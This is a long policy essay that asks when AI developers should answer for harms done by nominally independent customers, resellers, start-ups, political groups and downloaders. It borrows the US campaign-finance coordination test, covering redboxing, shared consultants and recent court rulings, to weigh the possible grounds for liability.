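# Who is responsible when AI harms are done by formally independent third parties

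## The parties and the problem

Suppose a company trains an AI model and sells access to it. One customer uses the model to write messages in the name of a bank's fraud department, and four hundred people move their savings, $2 million in all, into accounts the customer controls. When the victims complain, the company replies that the customer broke the terms of service and acted alone, and it keeps the $60,000 in fees that the customer paid.

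Whether the victims have a claim on the company is one case of an old question in law and ethics: when should one party be responsible for harm done by another? The question matters for AI because developers, the companies that build models, affect the world largely through other people. These include paying customers, resellers, start-ups, political groups and people who download a model for free, and developers often gain from what they do. An outsider is a proxy when its harmful act serves the interests of a company that did not commit the act. The fraudster is a proxy only in a weak sense, since the company earns some fees from him and would probably rather be rid of him. Other proxies have much closer ties to the company that gains.

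Versions of this dispute are already in court. A woman has sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, alleging that the chatbot encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. James Gates of North Carolina, who survived an alleged poisoning, sued in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *'She didn't act alone'* (2026) reports his allegation that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan his murder. OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*. Both suits are at an early stage.

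### From developer to victim

The fraud example has a company, a customer and victims. Real chains are often longer. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study that Microsoft helped to fund, describe four positions. The developer trains the model. A deployer adapts it to a particular use, typically on a cloud provider's machines, and several deployers may work on it one after another. The user gets output from it. At the far end is the "recipient", who experiences what the AI does without having had any part in producing it. When the AI's action does harm, the recipient is the victim. (The EU's AI Act cuts the chain differently: its word for the developer is "provider", and its "deployer" includes an organisation that simply uses the system.)

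Each party knows something the others don't. Suppose the example also includes a small software firm that built a messaging tool on the model and sold it to the fraudster. The developer knows how well the model can imitate a bank. The software firm knows, or could find out, who its clients are. Only the fraudster knows the plan. Reed and colleagues conclude that nobody in such a chain has a complete picture, and add that commercial secrecy makes the problem worse because companies keep what they know about a model's risks to themselves.

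*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) traces much of the difficulty to general-purpose models. The developer and deployer of a single-task system often build it together, and both can foresee the harms it might do. A general-purpose model changes as people build on it, which makes it harder to distinguish making the product from using it. EU law addresses one version of this problem by treating deployers as providers if they substantially modify a system or change its purpose.

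An AI system cannot be sued, because present law treats it as property, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency*. They imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent sends out further agents, which copy protected material on a large scale. The user gave a lawful instruction, and the developer can reply that it made a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. An autonomous system can therefore make it harder to hold a company responsible for a harm, much as a separate organisation can.

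### Independence on paper

A party is nominally independent when it is separate in law or on paper, regardless of how much another party controls it, funds it or plans with it. Separation on paper doesn't show who makes the decisions, and it is easy to create. It takes a registration, a bank account, some officers and perhaps a contract stating that neither side speaks for the other.

One example is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have given it $25 million. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) describes their support as personal, and states that the company has donated to no super PAC and does not direct Leading the Future. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading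 the Future* quotes text messages in which Nathan Leamer, who runs an affiliated nonprofit, counted OpenAI among his funders and wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that it had never received money from OpenAI and that its two leaders alone make the decisions.

A text message from someone a step down the funding chain is weak evidence of who decides at the top. The message and the denial about money could both be sincere if Leamer meant Brockman's gift when he wrote "OpenAI". That would still leave open whether money from a company's president counts as money from the company.

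### Cause, benefit and responsibility

Causing a harm, gaining from it and being answerable for it are easy to run together, and arguments about proxies often do so.

In the minimal sense, someone causes a harm if it would not have happened without something they did. By that test, the developer may have helped to cause the fraud, but so did the phone network and the bank that processed the transfers. The test can also be hard to apply. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives, but Lazzaro (2025), in *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question*, notes that the information was available elsewhere on the internet. If the man would have found it anyway, the chatbot saved him time and perhaps did not cause the harm. Lazzaro counters that difficulty sometimes protects people, because a tool that requires no skill can be used by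 those whom the effort would have stopped.

A party can benefit from a harm without causing it. A locksmith gets more business after a run of burglaries. An AI company gains if a newspaper ruins a rival's reputation with a false story, even if nobody at the company ever spoke to the newspaper. The $60,000 in the fraud example is a benefit, but an honest customer who sent the same number of requests would have paid the same amount.

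Being answerable means having to pay, repair, explain or accept blame. People can sometimes be answerable even if they did not benefit and nobody has proved them at fault. In much of Europe, for example, a parent may have to pay for a window that their child broke. So it is not enough for the victims to show that the company's model was useful to the fraudster, or that the company made money. They also need to show some further link between the company and the wrongdoer, or between the company and the harm, and the disagreement is over which links are sufficient.

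### Three kinds of liability

Liability is responsibility that a court can enforce. A party has primary liability for its own wrongful act or omission, as when a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist. Secondary liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed, and its two main forms are vicarious and contributory.

Vicarious liability follows from a relationship with the wrongdoer, such as employment or agency, and does not require proof of personal fault. The legal publisher Nolo gives the example of a delivery company whose driver causes a traffic accident. The company may have to pay even if it chose and trained the driver with care. Wicke (2012), in *Vicarious Liability*, gives the usual justification that an employer extends its reach through other people's work and in exchange takes on the added risk to outsiders. The employer can also insure against that risk and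 pass the cost on in its prices. Wicke reports that, with a few exceptions, European legal systems do not make a company vicariously liable for its independent contractors, a limit that matters a good deal for proxies.

Contributory liability is responsibility for intentionally helping or encouraging someone else to commit a wrong. A familiar example is the friend who keeps watch during a burglary. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) gives a copyright example, an agency that knowingly advertised infringing works. Elsewhere in the law of civil wrongs, contributory liability is usually called aiding and abetting.

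The same facts can support more than one kind of claim. If OpenAI itself had a duty to warn somebody about the Florida gunman, breaching that duty would bring primary liability. An allegation that the company intentionally helped him would be a secondary claim, and defeating it would not by itself defeat the primary one.

### What a company might have to do

Responsibility can take several forms, so people who agree that a company is "responsible" may still disagree about what it owes. One form is damages, which go to the victims. In the fraud example, these might be the full $2 million, or $60,000 if a court only took back the fees. Damages can also far exceed the provable loss. US copyright law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes. A jury awarded music companies $1 billion against Cox, an internet provider, over its subscribers' downloads, but the Supreme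 Court held in March 2026 that the evidence did not make Cox liable.

Fines go to the state, which can impose them even when no single victim has lost enough to sue. A duty to prevent harm applies before anyone gets hurt. For example, the company might have to check who its customers are, or close an account that sends thousands of messages in a bank's name. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, also want companies to recall or discontinue harmful products.

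Disclosure rules require a company only to describe its risks, and leave others to decide what to do about them. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told the US securities regulator. In half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either beforehand or in its next regular filing. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk in 67% of cases where a system had failed, made errors or come under attack, but in only 2% of cases of harm to society at large, such as damage to democratic processes. Companies have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, so a harm to outsiders appears in the filings only if it threatens the company's own finances. This kind of disclosure is a poor substitute for liability and partly depends on it. Allmendinger and colleagues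 suggest that public authorities could get more harms into the filings by holding companies responsible for them.

People can assign blame without going to court. Maitra and colleagues criticize AI companies for shifting blame onto users, for example with a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes and that users should check its answers. They accept that some users deserve blame too.

Victims also have a practical reason to seek compensation from parties further up the supply chain, such as the developer. The fraudster may be judgment-proof, meaning too poor, anonymous or distant to collect from. That explains why victims want someone else to pay, but it doesn't show that the developer should.

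### Five arrangements

The distance between a company and a wrongdoer varies a great deal, as five arrangements illustrate.

- The paying customer reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), a connection over which the customer's software sends requests to the developer's servers and receives answers. The model stays on machines that the developer controls, so the developer can refuse requests or close the account.
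- The commissioned reseller sells the developer's model to its own clients and earns a commission. Its contract obliges it to follow the developer's rules, but it hires its own staff and runs its own office.
- The licensed start-up builds a product on technology that it licenses from the developer. Its founders and engineers used to work there.
- The funded political group campaigns for laws that would suit the developer, using money from the developer's executives. The developer gives nothing in its own name and denies any part in the group's decisions.
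- The anonymous downloader takes an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers that determine its output) the developer has published for anyone to run or alter. The developer does not know who this person is and cannot take the model back.

The start-up resembles Character.AI, a chatbot company whose founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, had worked on chatbot technology at Google and were later rehired there. Families sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that Character.AI's chatbots had driven children to suicide or harmed them psychologically. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 the two companies agreed in principle to settle, which leaves open whether Google would have been held liable.

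Political funding comes from more than one side of the debate over AI regulation. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic, another developer, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates AI safety and has ties to three super PACs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First. The company's gift is the clearer link to Anthropic, because Amodei may have given as a private individual.

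A developer can cut off a paying customer within minutes, but it can do almost nothing about someone who has downloaded its model. How much it gains from third parties does not correspond to how much control it has over them. For example, a political group that pays the developer nothing could be worth more to it than any customer if the group helps defeat a costly law.

### Two opposite errors

If liability stops at legal separateness, a company can avoid responsibility by leaving its riskiest business to an outsider. It could choose an outsider with little money, take its share in fees or political advantage, and owe the victims nothing when their lawsuits bankrupt the outsider. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a milder form, in which software providers have shifted the management of risk to end-users who lack practical control over it. In politics, the links between the parties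 can be even harder to document. Johnston, in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, suspects but has not proved that a super PAC funds an AI-written news site.

The opposite error is to hold a company responsible for what strangers do. Cox knew that some subscribers downloaded music illegally, but the Supreme Court held that "merely providing a service to the general public" with such knowledge did not make it liable for their infringement. The ruling concerns copyright, but the same worry applies to AI developers. A developer that had to pay for every fraud would have reason to read all its customers' messages, turn away anyone it could not vet and stop publishing model weights, and much of the harm would fall on honest users. Reed and colleagues make the related objection that placing the whole burden on any single party would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and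 control.

A workable rule has to specify when a company is responsible for harm involving a third party. It could use any of six grounds. Under a coordination test, the company would be responsible if it planned the conduct with the wrongdoer. Under a control test, it would be responsible if it had the power to direct how the wrongdoer worked. Under a benefit test, it would be responsible if it profited from the harm. Under a knowledge test, it would be responsible if it knew of the wrong, or intended it, and kept helping. Loss of immunity would remove a special legal protection from an intermediary, a service that carries, hosts or arranges what others say or do, but victims would still have to prove their case. Unsafe design requires no tie to the wrongdoer, because the company would be responsible for its own decision to release a product that it could have made harder to misuse.

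## Coordination: the test in US campaign-finance law

US election law contains a detailed coordination test that people have argued over for fifty years. When an outsider pays for an advertisement that helps a candidate, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the campaign-finance laws, may have to decide whether the outsider acted alone or together with the campaign. An outsider who acted alone may spend any amount, but money spent in coordination with the campaign counts as a contribution to the candidate. Contributions are capped, and the limit for an individual donor is $3,500 per election, according to *NRSC v. FEC*, a law firm's briefing (Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues, 2026).

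### Why the law needs a test of independence

Congress capped campaign contributions in 1974 in response to the Watergate investigations, which had exposed deals between President Nixon's campaign and its donors. Justice Elena Kagan describes one of these deals in her dissent in the Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). The administration had decided not to raise price supports for milk. Nixon changed his mind after meeting with dairy leaders, and had his aides tell them to reaffirm a $2 million pledge to his campaign before he would announce the increase. The 1974 law let a person give a candidate up to $1,000 per election and independently spend up to $1,000 a year for or against a candidate.

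In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the limit on gifts and struck down the limit on independent spending. It regarded both as restrictions on speech, because reaching the public costs money. But a donor who has reached the cap on gifts can still say what he likes about the candidate, whereas a cap on his own spending restricts how much he can say. The justices also thought that independent spending was less likely to buy favours because of the "absence of prearrangement or coordination" with the candidate, according to the FEC's summary of the case, *Buckley v. Valeo*. They thought such spending might do little for a campaign or even backfire, as the Supreme Court (2001) recalled in a later case, known as *Colorado II*.

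The ruling works only if someone enforces the boundary between contributions and independent spending. A supporter can't give a candidate $50,000, but if he could ask the campaign which advertisement it wanted and then buy it, the cap on contributions would be useless. *Buckley* therefore allowed Congress to treat prearranged spending as a disguised contribution. In 2001 the Supreme Court wrote that Congress had drawn "a functional, not a formal, line", so how the spending came about matters more than who paid the bill.

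Two decisions in 2010 made the legality of much more political money depend on that line. *Citizens United v. FEC* concerned a nonprofit corporation that had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries. The Supreme Court held that corporations may spend without limit on political speech if they act independently of candidates, and said that such spending does not create corruption or the appearance of corruption.

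Two months after *Citizens United*, a federal appeals court extended its reasoning to groups that pool other people's money. Chief Judge David Sentelle wrote the opinion in *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission* (2010). SpeechNow planned to run only independent advertisements. One supporter wanted to give it $110,000, but the law allowed him to give only $5,000 a year. The FEC defended the limit by arguing that candidates benefit from such groups, feel grateful and reward the donors with access. Sentelle rejected this argument because, after *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court no longer counted gratitude and access as corruption. The court struck down the limits on what individuals could give to the group but upheld the requirement that the group report their contributions. Super PACs grew out of this decision.

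The FEC had in effect proposed a benefit test, and lost. Even if a candidate benefits enormously from a super PAC's spending and knows who paid for it, the spending isn't a contribution unless there was some contact.

### Payment, content and conduct

Under the FEC's rule, 11 CFR 109.21, an advertisement counts as coordinated only if it meets all three parts of a test. The eCFR's *What is a “coordinated communication”?* sets out the test in full.

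The payment part is simple. Someone other than the candidate or the party must have paid at least some of the cost.

The content part limits the rule to election-related advertisements. An advertisement qualifies if it republishes the campaign's own material, expressly urges people to vote for or against a candidate, or can only reasonably be read as doing so. It also qualifies if it names a House or Senate candidate and runs in that candidate's district or state within 90 days before an election. For presidential candidates, the period runs from 120 days before a state's primary through the day of the general election. The rule also covers certain broadcast advertisements that name a candidate shortly before the vote.

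An earlier version of the content part left a large gap because, outside those windows, it covered only republished material and explicit appeals to vote. A federal appeals court pointed out in 2008 that a candidate and a wealthy supporter could sign a contract to influence an election and have it printed on the front page of the *New York Times*, and the FEC would do nothing. In the Federal Register (2010), the government's official journal, the FEC responded by adding advertisements that can only reasonably be read as appeals to vote for or against a candidate. It rejected a proposal to cover any advertisement that the two sides had agreed on in order to influence an election, because investigators would have to work out people's private intentions. The Supreme Court had warned that a test of intent would discourage political speech by inviting a trial over every advertisement.

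Most disputes are about the conduct part. Any one of five kinds of conduct is enough:

- The campaign requests or suggests the advertisement, or agrees when the spender suggests it.
- The campaign is materially involved in decisions about the advertisement's content, audience, medium, outlet, timing or size.
- The two sides have a substantial discussion, in which the spender learns of the campaign's plans, projects, activities or needs, and that information is material to the advertisement.
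- They share a common vendor. The spender hires a firm that has done work such as polling or media strategy for the campaign in the previous 120 days, and the firm uses or passes on material information from that work.
- A former employee or contractor, who worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days, pays for the advertisement or works for whoever does, and uses or passes on such information.

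None of these requires an agreement. In 2002 Congress forbade the FEC to make "agreement or formal collaboration" a condition of coordination. If a campaign manager mentions over lunch that the campaign can't afford television advertisements in the last week, and her companion buys some for that week because of what she told him, the spending can count as a contribution even though they agreed to nothing. An investigator doesn't have to prove a deal, but does have to show that the conversation happened and that it shaped the advertisement, which is hard.

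The evidence for the 120-day limit is limited. The rule originally covered the whole election cycle, which is six years for a Senate seat. The FEC shortened the period in 2006, and the appeals court found in 2008 that it had not explained why. In 2010 the FEC kept the 120 days and defended them at greater length, relying mostly on people with campaign experience who said that plans and polls become outdated quickly. One said that if she missed a single weekly meeting, the plan had changed completely by the next. The FEC looked for data on how long campaign information stays useful and found none.

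### What the rule excuses

The FEC's *Coordinated communications*, a guide for campaigns, explains that there is no coordination through involvement, discussion, a vendor or a former employee if the spender got the material facts from a public source, such as a newspaper, a press release or the candidate's website. This exception does not apply to a request or suggestion. The FEC reasons that the rule is meant to stop the flow of inside knowledge, and information on a website is available to anyone. Campaigns take advantage of the exception by publicly posting hints for friendly groups, a practice called redboxing.

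A consulting firm can also work for a campaign and a super PAC at the same time if it sets up a firewall, a written policy that prohibits the two teams from passing information to each other. The firm must give the policy to all the employees, consultants and clients it affects. The firewall gives the firm a safe harbour, meaning protection for anyone who meets the stated conditions. The firm loses this protection if specific information indicates that the campaign's plans got through anyway, so a sceptic needs evidence of what people said to each other inside a private firm.

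Paragraph (b)(2) of the rule bears most directly on responsibility for third parties. Normally, when an advertisement is coordinated, the spender has made a contribution, and the candidate has received one and must report it. But if the coordination arose only through a common vendor or a former employee, the spender has still made a contribution, but the candidate has not received one. According to the FEC's *Coordinated and Independent Expenditures* (2003), the commissioners did not want to hold candidates responsible for contributions that they and their agents had done nothing to bring about.

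The candidate in such a case has gained from the advertisement, and inside knowledge of her campaign helped to shape it. She is still not responsible, because neither she nor anyone acting for her did anything. The FEC treats people as acting for her only if the campaign has given them actual authority, expressly or by implication. The sponsors of the 2002 law objected that campaigns could let junior staff carry information to outside groups, and another commenter warned that campaigns would have a reason not to control what their staff disclosed.

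### One advertisement, three versions

Suppose a supporter spends $200,000 on a television advertisement that praises a House candidate, and it runs in her district 30 days before the general election. He has given her campaign nothing else. The advertisement meets the payment part of the test because someone other than the candidate paid for it. It also meets the content part because it names a House candidate and runs in her district within 90 days of the election. Whether it counts as coordinated therefore depends on the conduct part.

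In the first version, he reads her website, hires an agency that has never worked for her and buys airtime. He has had no contact with the campaign, so his spending is independent and legal, although it is 57 times the most he could have given her directly.

Now suppose that before he buys the airtime, her campaign manager tells him that private polls show her losing retired voters and that the campaign has no money left to reach them. He moves the advertisement to daytime television. Their conversation counts as a substantial discussion, so the $200,000 becomes a contribution. He is $196,500 over the cap, and the campaign has accepted an illegal contribution.

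In the last version, he never speaks to the campaign. He hires its former polling firm, which stopped working for it 80 days earlier, and the firm uses the same private polls to recommend daytime television. He has still made a contribution $196,500 over the limit, but under (b)(2) the candidate is not treated as having received it. If the firm had left the campaign 130 days earlier, the common-vendor standard would not have applied to him either.

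In the last two versions, the same advertisement reaches the same voters and helps the candidate equally, but she has broken the law in only one of them.

### NRSC v. FEC

Political parties used to face separate limits on what they could spend in coordination with their own candidates, such as $65,300 for most House races. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down these limits 6–3 and overruled *Colorado II*, which had upheld them. The government agreed with the challengers, so the Court appointed an outside lawyer to defend the law.

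Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that campaign money can be restricted only to prevent quid pro quo corruption (the exchange of official acts for money) or its appearance. Reducing donors' influence, their access or the gratitude they earn is not a permissible aim. The remaining concern was that donors would get around the cap on contributions to candidates by giving much larger sums to a party, which would spend the money as the candidate wished.

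Kavanaugh thought other rules already dealt with this. Earmarking rules treat a gift to the party as a gift to the candidate if the donor directs it there by any "designation, instruction, or encumbrance". Disclosure rules put the payments on public record, where investigators can look for disguised gifts. In the majority's view, a donor who merely expects the party to help a certain candidate has not bribed anyone, because the party decides how to use the money and "the chain of attribution grows longer". Kavanaugh added that most states largely let parties coordinate as they please, and that no evidence of corruption by this route had appeared there.

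Kagan's dissent describes how one donor's money can reach a candidate through the party. A candidate can form a joint fundraising committee with the national party and all fifty state parties. A donor can then write a single cheque that covers $7,000 for the candidate's primary and general elections, $44,300 for the national party and $10,000 for each state party, or $551,300 in all. Most state parties quickly pass their share to the national party, sometimes on the same day. With the coordination limits gone, the national party can use the money to pay the candidate's bills, including rent and catering. In the case before the Court, a campaign had produced an advertisement on its own and sent the party the invoice, and the party replied, "Received. Will process."

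The donor in this scheme never gives an instruction, so the earmarking rules don't apply. Disclosure shows how much the donor gave but not what the candidate promised in return. Kagan's account of how money moves is more convincing than the majority's. The majority's strongest reply is the record of the states, which is real evidence, though people who make corrupt bargains try to hide them.

The decision does not change the rules for super PACs. It states in a footnote that it does not address coordinated spending by outside groups, and Hong and colleagues advise their clients that the restrictions on those groups remain in effect. But the majority's narrow view of corruption also narrows the purpose of 11 CFR 109.21. If the only permissible aim is to prevent the sale of official acts, contact between a campaign and a spender matters because it gives them a chance to make such a sale.

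### Borrowing the test for AI companies

Someone who wanted to apply the test to AI companies might argue like this:

1. A candidate and a super PAC are separate parties, and the candidate gains from what the super PAC does. An AI company and its proxy stand in the same relation.
2. Election law holds the candidate answerable for the super PAC's spending only if there was contact between them about it, however much the candidate gained.
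3. The reason for that rule applies equally to AI companies.
4. So an AI company should be answerable for harm by its proxy only if there was contact between them about it.

The comparison in the first step is fair, and the second step describes the law accurately if (b)(2) is kept in mind. The third step is the weak one. The law professor Bradley Smith (2013) gives the usual explanation in *'Super PACs' and the Role of 'Coordination' in Campaign Finance Law*. On his reading of *Buckley*, neither speech nor the influence that comes from spending money on it can corrupt, and the government may restrict only the conduct of bargaining for favours. On this view, an independent advertisement wrongs nobody, and contact with the candidate turns a lawful act into a regulated one.

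Fraud is wrong regardless of who else was involved. The First Amendment does not protect fraud or sexual images of real children. (Images made without a real child are a harder case in US law, because the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on them in 2002.) Physical injury is not speech. In these cases, the proxy has not done anything the First Amendment protects that would explain why the company's gain should not count as a ground for responsibility.

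Independence also makes a corrupt bargain between spender and candidate less likely, and campaign-finance law is meant to prevent that bargain. Outside elections, independence can't reduce the risk of harm in this way. In the bank fraud, for example, four hundred people lose $2 million whether or not the customer ever spoke to anyone at the developer.

The free-speech reason does apply to the funded political group, because its advertisements are political speech. But the FEC's rule would not settle the dispute about OpenAI and Leading the Future, because it concerns contact with candidates and parties, and a donor is neither. Donors may run a super PAC themselves. David Keating, for example, was SpeechNow's president, planned to give it $5,500 and decided which advertisements it would run. So if OpenAI did have a say in Leading the Future's decisions, which the company denies, that would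 be evidence of control but not coordination in the FEC's sense.

Liability could lead developers to turn away honest users, which would partly be a harm to speech too. That is a reason to choose the grounds of liability carefully, but it doesn't show that contact is the only acceptable ground.

Coordination is one good ground for responsibility among several. Investigators can establish it from emails and meetings, without proving what anyone at the company privately intended. A hint can be enough to count as coordination, and so can agreeing to someone else's idea. Suppose a developer's sales manager suggests to the commissioned reseller that its clients could flood a regulator's consultation with letters from invented citizens, and the reseller arranges it. The developer should answer for that, even though the reseller supplied the staff and the money and nobody signed an agreement.

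Taken literally, though, the conduct standards would also catch innocent people. Developers routinely talk to customers about their needs and about technical details that are not public. A support engineer who helps a fraudster's software send messages faster is materially involved in how those messages go out, even if she doesn't know what they say. Election law rarely has this problem, because people who discuss an advertisement for a candidate know what they are discussing. A version for AI would have to cover only contact about the harmful act itself and would probably have to require some knowledge of that act, which would bring it close to aiding-and-abetting law.

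The test would also miss many cases. The anonymous downloader has no contact with the developer, so the developer would never be answerable for him, even if the victims' complaint is that it released the model. The licensed start-up employs the developer's former engineers, but the 120-day window reflects how quickly campaign plans go stale, and the engineers' knowledge of how a model works and where its safeguards fail may stay useful for much longer. Under the logic of (b)(2), the start-up would be answerable for using that knowledge and the developer would not. That seems right if the engineers simply left with what they knew, but wrong if the developer also licensed the technology to them, since the licence is the developer's own act.

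Kavanaugh's remark about the chain of attribution would also cause trouble if courts applied it to fraud. In a case about speech, each independent decision between the donor and the candidate is a reason for the state to hold back. By the same reasoning, a developer could put two resellers between itself and the fraudster and point out that each had made its own choices.

Of the test's parts, the firewall would transfer worst to AI. Election law is meant to keep campaigns and outside spenders from talking to each other, so it makes sense to reward a firm that keeps them apart. But an AI developer ought to notice what its customers are doing, warn them about risks, and ask questions when an account starts sending thousands of messages in a bank's name. Under a borrowed coordination test, those conversations could count against the developer, and it would be legally safer with a written policy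 that kept its staff from learning how customers use its system.

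## How formally independent political groups work together

Campaigns and super PACs have had time since 2010 to learn what the coordination test permits. They have found the exception for public information especially useful, and campaigns exploit it by redboxing.

### Redboxing

Sharma's *Voters Need to Know* describes how Senator Jon Tester's campaign changed 56 words on its website on 11 October 2018. Tester, a Democrat, was running for re-election in Montana, which Donald Trump had won easily two years earlier. A red box on the site offered to tell visitors what Montanans needed to know, and the page behind it now said that Tester's opponent, Matt Rosendale, was "no friend of veterans". The page listed four votes Rosendale had cast in the state legislature, supported by a seven-page file of news clips and voting records. Five days later two outside groups, VoteVets and Majority Forward,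 bought $850,000 of airtime for an advertisement in which a Vietnam veteran criticized Rosendale for each of the four votes.

A redbox is a message about the candidate or her opponent, set apart from the rest of the site by a signal such as a coloured box or the phrase "voters need to know". Many redboxes also say whom to target, or supply photographs and video for outsiders to use. One example in Campaign Legal Center's *Voters Need to Know that “Redboxing” Remains a Widespread Problem* says that Asian American and Pacific Islander voters need to see a message immediately on streaming services, YouTube and television in their own languages, which is information ordinary voters have no use for.

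Sharma argues that redboxes are illegal requests for advertisements. Campaigns deny that they are requesting anything and rely on the exception for public information. The FEC has decided that requests posted publicly for a general audience do not count as illegal coordination, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Embrace ‘Redboxing’ Loophole in Hot Congressional Races*. In 2022, commissioners from both parties dismissed a complaint alleging that a campaign and a super PAC had coordinated through social media.

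Sharma has the better reading of the rule, because the FEC's exception does not apply to requests, and a request is still a request if other people can read it. But requests are hard to tell from ordinary campaigning, since every candidate's website contains what the candidate would like voters to hear. Sharma proposes that the FEC identify the signs of a request and shift the burden of proof to the accused. Bailey, in *Redboxing, Reverse Redboxing, and Buckley*, objects that such rules would raise serious First Amendment problems, because *Buckley* gave particular weight to candidates' freedom to make their views known.

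Bailey also expects campaigns to find other methods, and some already have. Never Back Down, a super PAC, supported Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign with $82.5 million he had raised to run for governor. It posted debate advice for him on its consultants' website, including to "take a sledgehammer" to his rival Vivek Ramaswamy. Bailey calls this reverse redboxing because the outside group sent the signals and the candidate received them. A rule about what campaigns may post would not have affected it.

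### How common it is

Gabriel Foy-Sutherland and Saurav Ghosh identified more than two hundred candidates for federal office who used redboxing in the 2022 midterm elections. These candidates often benefited from hundreds of times more super PAC spending than other candidates did. Ghosh works for Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns against redboxing, but it describes the relationship only as a correlation in its summary of the study.

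The obvious confounder is how close the race was. A congressman who always wins by forty points has little reason to post a redbox, and super PACs have little reason to spend money on him. In a close race, the campaign wants help and outside groups want to give it. Closeness alone could therefore produce a very large difference in spending between candidates with and without redboxes, even if no super PAC had ever read one. A fairer comparison would be between candidates in equally close races.

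Cases like Tester's are better evidence that outside groups follow the instructions, because the details of the advertisements match them, but they don't show that redboxes attract more money. Without the redbox, VoteVets and Majority Forward might have spent the same $850,000 on an advertisement about something else. Even if so, the campaign would have helped decide how outsiders spent the money, which the coordination rules exist to prevent.

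In 2026 NOTUS looked at the websites of candidates in the closest House and Senate races. More than a dozen Democrats and at least one Republican had redboxes, and so did both parties' House campaign committees. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, regularly attacks billionaire donors. His campaign used its site to ask for messages about capping insulin costs, buying cheaper drugs from Canada and opposing "puppet politicians". Lone Star Rising, a super PAC funded mainly by the billionaire Reid Hoffman, spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on an advertisement that made all three points and used the words "puppet politicians". It ran in the three media markets that the campaign had listed as most important, and in several others.

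Independent groups do not always follow a candidate's request exactly. Maura Sullivan, a candidate in New Hampshire, wanted her name in the first five seconds of any advertisement, but VoteVets took eleven seconds to name her.

The Democrats' House committee told NOTUS that it intends its pages for the general public. That is hard to believe, because the pages list ZIP codes for digital advertising. The same claim would be even harder to believe from Scott Singer, a Republican candidate in Florida, whose site linked to its memo only through a thin line at the bottom of the page. Five Democrats took their pages down after NOTUS asked about them, which suggests embarrassment but doesn't show that they broke the law. Sean Cooksey, a former Republican FEC commissioner, called the criticism "pearl-clutching" and defended redboxing as free speech.

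### Shared consultants

A campaign and a super PAC can also hire the same consulting firm. The FEC's rule allows this unless the firm uses or passes on the campaign's private information. *Political Consulting Firms Made $1.4 Billion*, a study by the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, added up payments in the 2018 and 2020 elections to firms that worked for both a candidate or party and an outside group in the same contest. Nearly 70 firms received $771.4 million from candidates and parties and $628.2 million from outside groups. Ten firms received more than 90% of the money, and the Democratic firm GMMB and its affiliates received over $930 million.

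The $1.4 billion measures how much opportunity there was for coordination, and some of it presumably went to broadcasters for airtime. The total would also include a firm with an honest and effective firewall. The individual cases are more worrying because, in several, the same person at a consulting firm signed the ad-buying forms for both the candidate and the super PAC. A written policy that keeps two teams apart is useless if one person belongs to both. In Ohio's 2018 Senate race, James Renacci's campaign and a super PAC began attacking his opponent at almost the same time. One firm worked for both and hosted the super PAC's website on its own server.

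Public Citizen points out that the public can't check whether a firewall works, or even whether it exists. It supported the Freedom to Vote Act, a bill that would count as coordination any case where a firm works for both a candidate and an outside group in the same contest, whatever policy the firm had adopted. This rule would be much easier to enforce because investigators would need only the contracts, but it would penalize even firms that had passed no information between the two clients.

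### Correct the Record

Correct the Record, a super PAC that supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, announced that it was working with her campaign, an admission investigators rarely get. The group relied on the internet exemption, a 2006 FEC rule under which a political message posted online for free does not count as a coordinated communication. The FEC wanted individual citizens to be able to write about elections without reporting the cost of their internet connection.

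Correct the Record was a much larger operation. *Campaign Legal Center and Catherine Hinckley Kelley v. Federal Election Commission* (Pillard, 2024), a federal appeals court opinion from Washington, describes what the group allegedly did. Thirty paid staff defended Clinton while she testified to Congress about the Benghazi attack, and put out 18 news releases in one morning. The group commissioned a poll during a debate, hired a firm to get Clinton's supporters onto radio and television, and announced it would spend over $1 million on a team to confront her critics online. In October 2016, Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that the group had spent up to $5.95 million in coordination with Clinton's campaign, and that neither had reported any of it as a contribution. The group could legally have contributed no more than $2,700 per election.

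The FEC's lawyers recommended finding reason to believe that the group and the campaign had broken the law. Such a finding requires four votes from the six-member commission, and two seats were vacant. The four sitting commissioners split evenly along party lines, and they closed the case in June 2019.

The two who had voted against an investigation thought the exemption covered whatever a group spent to produce a free online post. They considered the debate poll exempt because the polling firm had put the results on its website. They accepted that some of the work, such as contacting reporters, had little to do with the internet. For that spending, they wanted evidence that the group and the campaign had coordinated each payment.

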